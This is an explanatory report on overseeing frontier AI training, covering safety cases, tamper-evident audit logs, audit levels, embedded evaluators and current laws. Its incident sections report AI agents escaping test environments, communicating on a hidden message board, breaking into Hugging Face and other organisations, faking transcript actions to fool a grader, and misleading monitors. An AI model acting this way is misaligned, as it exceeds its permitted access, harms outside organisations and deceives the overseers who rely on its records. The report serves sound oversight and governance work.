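| Setting | One data centre; 40 engineers have access; nobody uses Teasel for other work until the tests are over | Weights on Fenwick's servers; identified customers; safeguards switched on |
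| Argument | Teasel will probably be too weak to carry out a major attack. If it isn't, fortnightly tests will reveal this while few people have access. Likely thieves can't reach the weights. | Teasel could help with a major attack, but safeguards block such requests. Monitoring catches users who get past them, and Fenwick can cut those users off within an hour. |
| Evidence | Small trial runs; the accuracy of forecasts for two earlier models; a practice break-in by a security firm | Tests of the finished model; an outside tester's attempts to defeat the safeguards; a drill in cutting off access |
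| Main doubt | Teasel may gain skills that the small runs gave no hint of | Thousands of users will have longer than the tester's four weeks |

The February case depended on a forecast, which Teasel then exceeded on cyberattack tests. The case's main argument, that Teasel would be too weak, was no longer true, so Fenwick could not just add the new scores. The September case needed a different argument, based on safeguards. It had better evidence because Fenwick could test the actual model, but by then Fenwick had already taken whatever risks came with training the model and storing its weights.

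*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises both a separate safety case for pretraining and cases that concentrate on release. It compares frontier AI with aircraft engines. Engineers test how well an engine withstands a bird strike, but that test is only one of many steps in a safety argument that also covers how they designed and built the engine. A developer that writes only a release case tends to argue that the model behaved well in tests and to leave out the decisions that shaped it. Separate cases for each stage can also hide connections between the stages. For example, Fenwick's choice of training data in February affects which safeguards Teasel needs in September.

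The criticism is fair, but a decision is still needed in February, based only on the evidence available then. Fenwick could answer most of the criticism by keeping one safety case from start to finish and revising it at each decision.

### Judging confidence and keeping the case current

A safety case that depends on several steps can be less credible than any one of them. Suppose Fenwick's argument has three steps, all of which must hold, and a reviewer is 90% sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be only 73% sure that the whole argument holds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

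Backup safeguards have the opposite effect. If either of two safeguards is enough to stop an attack, and each fails 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time, provided the failures are unrelated. But one trick for disguising a request might defeat both. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker finds such a trick, the chance of failure is at least 5%, no matter how many safeguards with the same weakness Fenwick adds.

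For AI, these percentages are mostly judgements, because nobody has a long record of failures to count. The arithmetic still helps identify the step that matters most. In February, that step is the claim that the fortnightly tests would reveal a dangerous skill, because if the forecast is wrong, the case still holds only if the tests detect the error.

A case also goes out of date when the model, its setting or the evidence changes. Teasel's case would have needed revising at least three times. In July a team began using an early version to write training code, which broke the condition that nobody would use it for other work. The cyberattack results then undermined the argument about weak capabilities, and after release a user found a way past the safeguards. To catch such changes, Fenwick could record for each step what observation would undermine it and who is watching for it. It could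 also set an expiry date, like the six-month limit in the September case. The overseer's rules on material changes would determine which revisions the overseer had to see.

### The search for confirming evidence

Critics in older industries have a more basic objection. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook evidence that it isn't. The British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, similarly found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the plane was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

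An AI developer has even more room to go wrong in this way, because it chooses the tests, runs most of them and has a lot of money at stake in the results. If its staff make little effort to find a dangerous skill and don't find it, the developer can present this in the safety case as evidence that the skill is absent.

One reply, proposed by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*, is to appoint a challenger whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision. The challenger would object before the decision is made, and a record would show whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. They also want developers to state in advance what would show a system to be unsafe, as medical researchers define success before a trial begins. If Fenwick had written in February that three successful attacks out of ten would defeat its safety case, it could not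 easily have decided in August that four were acceptable.

Defenders can also say that the bias exists with or without a safety case. A company that publishes only test scores has still chosen the tests, and a written argument at least gives outsiders specific steps to attack. A safety case is therefore most useful when a hostile reader can check it. The reader needs access to the evidence and enough time, and an overseer who receives the case a week before training has neither.

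### From notification to approval

In the second stage of Belfield's path from notification to approval, a company would submit a risk assessment or safety case covering expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Independent assessors might comment on it, or outside auditors might carry out the assessment. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the training run, and would refuse if the company could not show that the risks were low enough.

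To enforce this, Belfield proposes preventing companies that refuse to take part from accumulating the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training needs, and having the authorities halt undeclared runs. This assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, ended that dependence.

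Approval before training has the same weakness as the February safety case, because the regulator must rely on forecasts. Nobody could prove in February what Teasel would be able to do, so the early decision is better suited to questions the company can already answer, such as whether it can protect the weights and whether it will stop if a test goes badly. Belfield's path includes a separate decision before release, when independent tests are available and the regulator could demand more testing or stronger safeguards.

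Lawmakers as well as academics are now considering approval requirements. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports on an American bill that would require federal permits for work on advanced AI.

### A second consent for decisions that cannot be undone

A narrower proposal would reserve the strictest control for irreversible decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such a decision means nothing unless somebody can prevent it beforehand. They would apply the rule used for nuclear weapons, where two officers must each turn a key, to any decision to run an AI system that acts faster than people can respond. Under their proposal, the system should not run without two separate approvals.

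Publishing Teasel's weights would clearly count as irreversible, but starting the training run would not, at least in the same sense, because Fenwick could stop it and delete the weights if nobody had stolen them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would cover large training runs by placing an independent supervisor inside each company. The supervisor could stop those runs, the release of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, so that no company could cut off the money after a disagreement.

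A second key adds little protection if both keyholders want the same thing. Two Fenwick executives might catch each other's mistakes, but they would share the company's interest in beating its rivals. An outside supervisor would not, though it would still depend on Fenwick for information. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract that takes effect only once enough companies have signed, because a company that bound itself alone could fall behind. They concede that a contract would not bind an unwilling company and that lasting oversight would need a law. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

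Both signatures could also become a formality if AI agents prepare the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as starting large training runs, deploying models internally or shutting agents down. Companies would also explain how those people form their own judgement instead of approving whatever an agent recommends, and report any case where an agent bypassed the limits.

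### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these proposals base the duty to declare on the compute of a single training run. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it should depend on a property of the company instead. For example, the duty could apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

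Their main argument is that compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved by learning to reason at length before it answered, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Compute is also hard to define. For example, a regulator has to decide whether to count the operations that produced artificial training data, or those wasted on a failed run. Companies would have reason to prefer whichever definition kept their models below the threshold.

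A declaration about one training run would not cover risks that don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or hire a saboteur without checking his background. It might also create a risk by combining a capable model that knows nothing about dangerous biology with a weak model that does know about it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and the precautions they have taken, and report major decisions in between. Nobody would then have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. The American proposal of 2024 was partly similar. The size of a training run or cluster triggered the duty to report, but companies had to file every quarter and answer questions about security and ownership as well as training.

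A company might try to avoid having to declare anything by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. If dangerous capabilities became cheap, though, a company spending far less than $1 billion could build a dangerous model without declaring it, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

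The details of a run still matter under a company-level trigger. Fenwick spends about $900 million on training Teasel, including the second round of post-training, so its other research would almost certainly push its total spending above the $1 billion threshold. Its regular report could still include Teasel's compute, location and stopping conditions, as well as the team that began using an early version in July, whether or not anyone regarded that version as a new model.

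## Keeping records and auditing them afterwards

If oversight relied on auditing records, Fenwick would have to show an auditor in November what it had done since it began training Teasel. How well it could show this would depend on what its staff and computers recorded at the time, and on whether anyone could have changed the records since.

Incidents at two companies put this method to a hard test in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its logs and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations' systems, in some cases months earlier.

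### What a useful record contains

Developers already use experiment-tracking software to store the settings and scores of each training run, and version control to keep old copies of the code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that these tools serve engineers and often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. It proposes an audit trail, a chronological record that links technical events to the decisions behind them and makes any alteration detectable.

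They give the example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running that day, with which instructions, and who had authorised it. In many organisations they would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. Some laws now require parts of such a record, but a useful one for Teasel would include at least these entries:

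| Entry | Example | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | In week six, version 2 replaces version 1, with a list of the files removed | Which data Teasel learned from |
| Code and settings | The training program and its settings for each run | Whether someone could repeat the run |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the weights every few days | Which version of Teasel a test or a team used |
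| Evaluation result | Four of ten simulated attacks succeed; date, checkpoint and full output | Whether Fenwick knew of the skill before it widened access |
| Approval or waiver | A director lets 200 engineers use Teasel, with reasons and conditions | Who accepted the risk |
| Agent transcript | Everything an AI agent read, wrote and ran during a task | What the model did |

The entries are much more useful if they refer to each other. A test score means little if the auditor can't tell which checkpoint produced it. A missing entry can also be evidence. If the access log shows a team using an early checkpoint in July and there is no matching approval, either nobody made the decision or nobody recorded it.

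Ojewale and colleagues would record waivers as separate entries. A waiver shows that Fenwick knew about a rule and chose to make an exception, which an overseer may judge quite differently from overlooking the rule.

Transcripts take up the most space. They usually include the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and can run to millions of words for a single task. They also contain trade secrets, so developers are reluctant to show them to outsiders.

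### Making the record hard to alter

Fenwick's staff write the log, and some of them may later wish it said something else. Engineers guard against this with hashes, the short fingerprints that change with almost any change to a file. In a chained log, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)

A toy version can be worked out by hand. To get an entry's fingerprint, you add the previous fingerprint to the number in the entry, multiply the sum by 37 and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

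| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 412 files removed from the data | (0 + 412) × 37 = 15,244 | 244 |
| Checkpoint 58 saved | (244 + 58) × 37 = 11,174 | 174 |
| 4 simulated attacks succeed | (174 + 4) × 37 = 6,586 | 586 |
| 200 engineers given access | (586 + 200) × 37 = 29,082 | 082 |

Suppose a manager later changes the 4 to a 2. That entry's fingerprint should now be 512, and the last one should be 344. An auditor who repeats the arithmetic will see that the stored fingerprints don't match the entries.

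The manager could also overwrite the fingerprints, which would make the log consistent again, so Fenwick needs an outside timestamp too. Every evening it sends the latest fingerprint to someone independent, who records the number and the date. If that person has held 082 since August and the chain now ends in 344, the mismatch shows that the log was changed. The outsider receives only a number, so Fenwick reveals no secrets.

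The toy function would not catch a manager who changed the 2 and then raised the number of engineers from 200 to 274, because the second change brings the last fingerprint back to 082. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces fingerprints of up to 78 digits, and its designers aimed to make such a compensating change impossibly slow to find.

Even a perfect chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since they were timestamped. Fenwick can rewrite today's entries until they are timestamped this evening, and it can enter something false or leave something out. Automatic entries can help reveal omissions. If the test software logs the start of every evaluation before anyone knows the score, the auditor can investigate any start that has no result.

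Fingerprints also can't restore a lost original, so someone other than the people being audited should keep a copy. The AI model being audited may be able to reach the log too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 7% of the transcripts examined from the OpenAI incident contained actions that agents had faked. The agents expected an automated grader to read the transcripts. All the fakes found were small experiments, but a hash chain would not have caught them, because the entries were already false when the system wrote them.

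An outside organization that keeps sensitive records also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its AI services in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they accessed no sensitive information.

### How an audit proceeds

The auditor and the company first agree on what the audit will cover. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists three areas: the model itself; the technical systems around it, such as logging and access controls; and governance, meaning who may approve or stop what. The paper is about a company's own audit department, but an outside auditor faces the same choice. Findings about governance last longer than findings about the model, which go out of date fastest because the model and the methods of attacking it keep changing.

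The audit's scope determines how much access the auditor needs. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: structural information, such as policies and organisation charts; internal reports; interviews and incident records; and technical material, such as code and logs. An auditor who sees only the policies can confirm that Fenwick has a rule about testing before internal use, but needs the logs to check whether Fenwick followed it. To limit leaks, Fenwick could let auditors read its most sensitive records only in a secure room and for a fixed time.

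Auditors can rarely read every record, so they take samples. If 5% of Fenwick's access decisions lack an approval, a random sample of 59 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^59). Auditors can therefore find habitual carelessness with little effort by sampling, but they are likely to miss a single disastrous event.

The auditor then drafts findings and lets the company correct errors of fact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company has selected. Each finding would also carry conditions, so that it lapses when the model or its safeguards change. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. To address their own incentives, auditors would disclose financial ties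 to the company and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

### What different levels of audit can establish

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust each deserves.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | For a limited time, mostly on one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Whether that system has the properties claimed for it | What happens elsewhere in the company |
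| AAL-2 | With more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Whether practices across the company support its main safety claims | Whether someone has hidden evidence |
| AAL-3 | Across the full range of systems, processes and risks, taking still less on trust | Whether company-wide claims hold, with greater confidence | Whether a determined deception has succeeded |
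| AAL-4 | Continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Whether the standards they audit against are good enough |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no audit available today can rule out a serious effort to deceive the auditors.

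For Teasel, an AAL-1 auditor could repeat the September tests on the finished model, but would probably not hear about the early version that a team used in July. An AAL-2 auditor who could read access logs and interview staff might well find it. The levels measure confidence rather than safety, so a very thorough audit could also show conclusively that Fenwick's safeguards are bad.

### Evaluators inside the company

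Outside testers usually send questions to a model over the internet, so they can't see whether the company's monitors work or whether anyone reads the alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for placing independent evaluators in the company's offices, with access like that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators could then follow up on a surprising result the same day, and the company could keep its most sensitive material on its own premises. Inspectors already work on site in industries such as nuclear power and banking.

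The first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues regard this as proof that the arrangement is feasible, but a three-week test by one person of some of its monitoring systems isn't enough to vouch for a whole company.

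They therefore recommend continuous assessment, covering at least how internal agents are monitored, what limits are placed on them, and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators would publish a detailed report every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether a removal affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matured, to a government body. The drawbacks include staff time, legal exposure and the risk that an evaluator takes a trade secret to a rival.

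The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers were getting employee-level access at Anthropic.

METR's reviews of Anthropic that autumn show a trade-off between access and publication. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

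In November METR could draw on extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. Deeper access probably improved METR's conclusions, but it also made them harder for anyone else to check, because readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

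### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The fullest account of the July intrusion is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It gives this sequence, in universal time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
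| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
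| 19 July | An alert goes off about new activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders begin stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI's monitoring tool gave a usable warning 14 days before the intrusion began. Responders worked out that agents were using the message board that was later central to the attack, but they let the evaluation continue. On 5 July responders found a serious breach, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists these among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

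OpenAI had no rule for what staff must do when agents cross a boundary, and more logging would not have fixed that. It now plans to define levels of severity that require escalation and to decide who may halt an evaluation.

Hugging Face's announcement did not lead OpenAI straight to its own agents either. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The search that uncovered the link began with the 19 July alert about different activity. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and that its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could be confident of the link only after comparing their records.

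OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and ruled out questions about its safeguards and its own investigation. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.

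The records still supported a detailed reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They also learned a good deal about the records' weaknesses:

- The first set had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI supplied 1,196 for the last visit, after the investigators had reported that their data was incomplete.
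- The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps.
- Transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.
- They could not exclude later tampering, because agents had gained further control of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board.

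Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied but weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

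The agreed scope did not cover why the agents had learned to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents and analyse the training data. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that others have asked the company to preserve documents.

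### Anthropic's three incidents and the one it missed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. In each, the evaluation instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

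The three incidents involved six runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, an auditor would have had to examine about 55,000 runs. Finding events this rare requires searching the whole archive, which in practice means letting AI do most of the reading.

The search also missed an incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had used an AI agent to decide which transcripts might involve internet access, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

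Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read those, so Claude read them instead. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

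This is much better evidence than the July review, but finding four known cases again doesn't show how many unknown ones a search would catch. Anthropic also tested new monitors, which read transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. They missed one because the model's written reasoning led them to classify its environment as a simulation. An auditor could measure such failures by planting known bad transcripts in the archive and counting how many the search finds.

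Anthropic also used the records to revise its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, after staff reran the models from points in the old transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. It could run these experiments because it had kept working copies of the models as well as the transcripts.

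METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It has broader access than it had at OpenAI. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

### How long discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start, 7 from the end | An alert about later activity, then a comparison of records |
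| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, later ones among the first three | Undated in the July account | 24 July | At most 114 days | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, the fourth | January | August | 182 to 242 days | Collecting transcripts for METR |

Anthropic took a day to find events that had been in its files for up to 16 weeks. Nobody had looked for them until another company's embarrassment prompted the search. A routine monthly scan could have cut the delay for the April incident to about a month. It would have helped less with the January incident, which the first search method missed.

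Neither would have been possible if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts early. A 90-day retention limit would have erased everything from before 25 April by the time the review found the first three incidents. Even a 180-day limit would have erased the January transcripts before August.

The cases also suggest that an overseer shouldn't wait for victims to complain. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

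### Whether a prior declaration would have helped

A declaration alone would not have helped with the Anthropic incidents. The company would have told the overseer that its evaluations ran without internet access, because both it and the outside firm that built them believed this, but the statement would have been false.

Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began is one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. If a declaration had needed to include the results of such a check, someone would probably have found the open connection in January.

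The same test would have helped less at OpenAI, where agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A stopping condition fixed in advance looks more promising there. If OpenAI had committed to halting any evaluation in which agents reached the internet or set up their own communication channel, the on-call staff on 27 June would have been instructed to stop and would not have had to decide for themselves. That might have prevented the intrusion, or only postponed it, since OpenAI did shut down the affected system on 5 July but restarted its evaluations two days later without finding the other weaknesses.

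The declaration would also have had to cover internal tests of unreleased models. The attack happened during an evaluation, and the model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A duty that applied only to public releases would not have covered that evaluation. The company-wide duty that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could have covered it, provided that it required companies to declare such tests.

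## What present laws and bills require before and after

None of the main frontier AI laws in Europe, China or the American states requires developers to get permission before training a model. Most of the duties they impose apply around release, though some also cover a developer's internal use of its models. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models already in use and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another.

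California and the states that followed it chose mandatory assessment, which falls between record-keeping and approval. Large developers must examine their models' risks and publish the findings, but they still decide whether to release the models. The European Union also requires notification. China comes closest to approval, though only for services offered to the public. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary review that some critics regard as approval in practice. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would add annual audits and a power to stop work.

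| Regime and status | Before training | Before release | Records kept | Later audit | Power to stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, not specific to a run | Public report on the model | Originals of redacted text, for five years | None required | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar framework | Similar report | Similar to California | None required | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
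| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Framework and model report to the regulator | Technical documentation, for ten years under the Code | The Commission can demand documents and test the model | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023 | Nothing | Security assessment and filing | Assessment papers; network logs for six months | Inspections | Regulators can suspend the service | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
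| Executive Order 14409, framework completed in August 2026 but unpublished | Nothing | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None specified | None | None in the order itself | None |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill | Published framework; statement of who owns and runs the company | Public report on the model | Full audit reports, until five years after the model is withdrawn | Every year; continuous for the largest companies | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order |

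### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide on internal use. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

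Even if Fenwick had revenue of $5 billion a year, it could start training Teasel on 1 March without telling California about the run. A quarterly summary might mention the team that began using an early version in July, but Fenwick would write that summary itself, and the law doesn't require an independent audit of it.

This light touch is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can check their claims. Important choices about applying the law remain open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

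The maximum fine is too small to deter a large developer, so the law relies more on publicity and on employees, whom it protects if they report dangers. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. A separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls might have covered the break-in. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life.

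New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but the governor and legislature made it similar to California's law. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois followed with SB 315, another law based on published frameworks.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Teasel's planned total is 33 times that, so if Fenwick intended to sell it in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission before training began. Fenwick would only have to show that the model crosses the threshold, and would not have to attach a training plan or a safety case.

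The Act also requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

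Signatories write a safety framework that includes an estimate of when their models will reach the next level of risk. They also name points during development, such as reaching a certain amount of compute or giving a wider group of users access, at which they will run lighter tests. If Fenwick had chosen wider access as one of these points, it would have had to test Teasel before the team started using it in July. California's law doesn't require a developer to commit to such tests during training.

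A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report sets out the risks, the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead, so it resembles a safety case. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one. It must usually have outside evaluators test the model too. It must also keep documentation about the model for at least ten years, but need not keep every transcript.

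The Commission doesn't have to approve the report, but since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to restrict or recall one. At 3% of turnover, Fenwick's maximum fine would be $150 million. A fine that size would deter the company from saving $50 million on an evaluation if it thought the chance of being caught was above one in three.

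These duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. They may therefore not cover a prototype that stays inside the company, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### China

China's rules apply when a company offers AI to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. The measures exempt research and development that the company doesn't offer to the public. Officials check the filing and can test the service. In practice, a company can't release a chatbot to the public until they have accepted the filing.

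The assessment has numerical pass marks. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. An overseer can check such results easily, and a developer knows in advance what it must achieve.

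Most of the questions in China's pre-launch review concern content, including political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could pass and still be able to break into a well-defended network. China's system is a working example of approval before public launch, but it provides little evidence on whether reviewers can recognise the dangers that concern American and European lawmakers. The rules also do not cover a company that uses a powerful model only for its own research.

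### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the federal order of 2 June 2026 published in the Federal Register, deals with AI's use in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. It required several agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified set of tests that the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer could also work with the government to choose those partners.

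The 30 days come before that early release, so a developer could spend a month with government testers, then a further and possibly long period with selected partners, before releasing the model to the public. None of this applies to training or internal use. The order also states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several gaps in voluntary review. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models also give attackers a new target.

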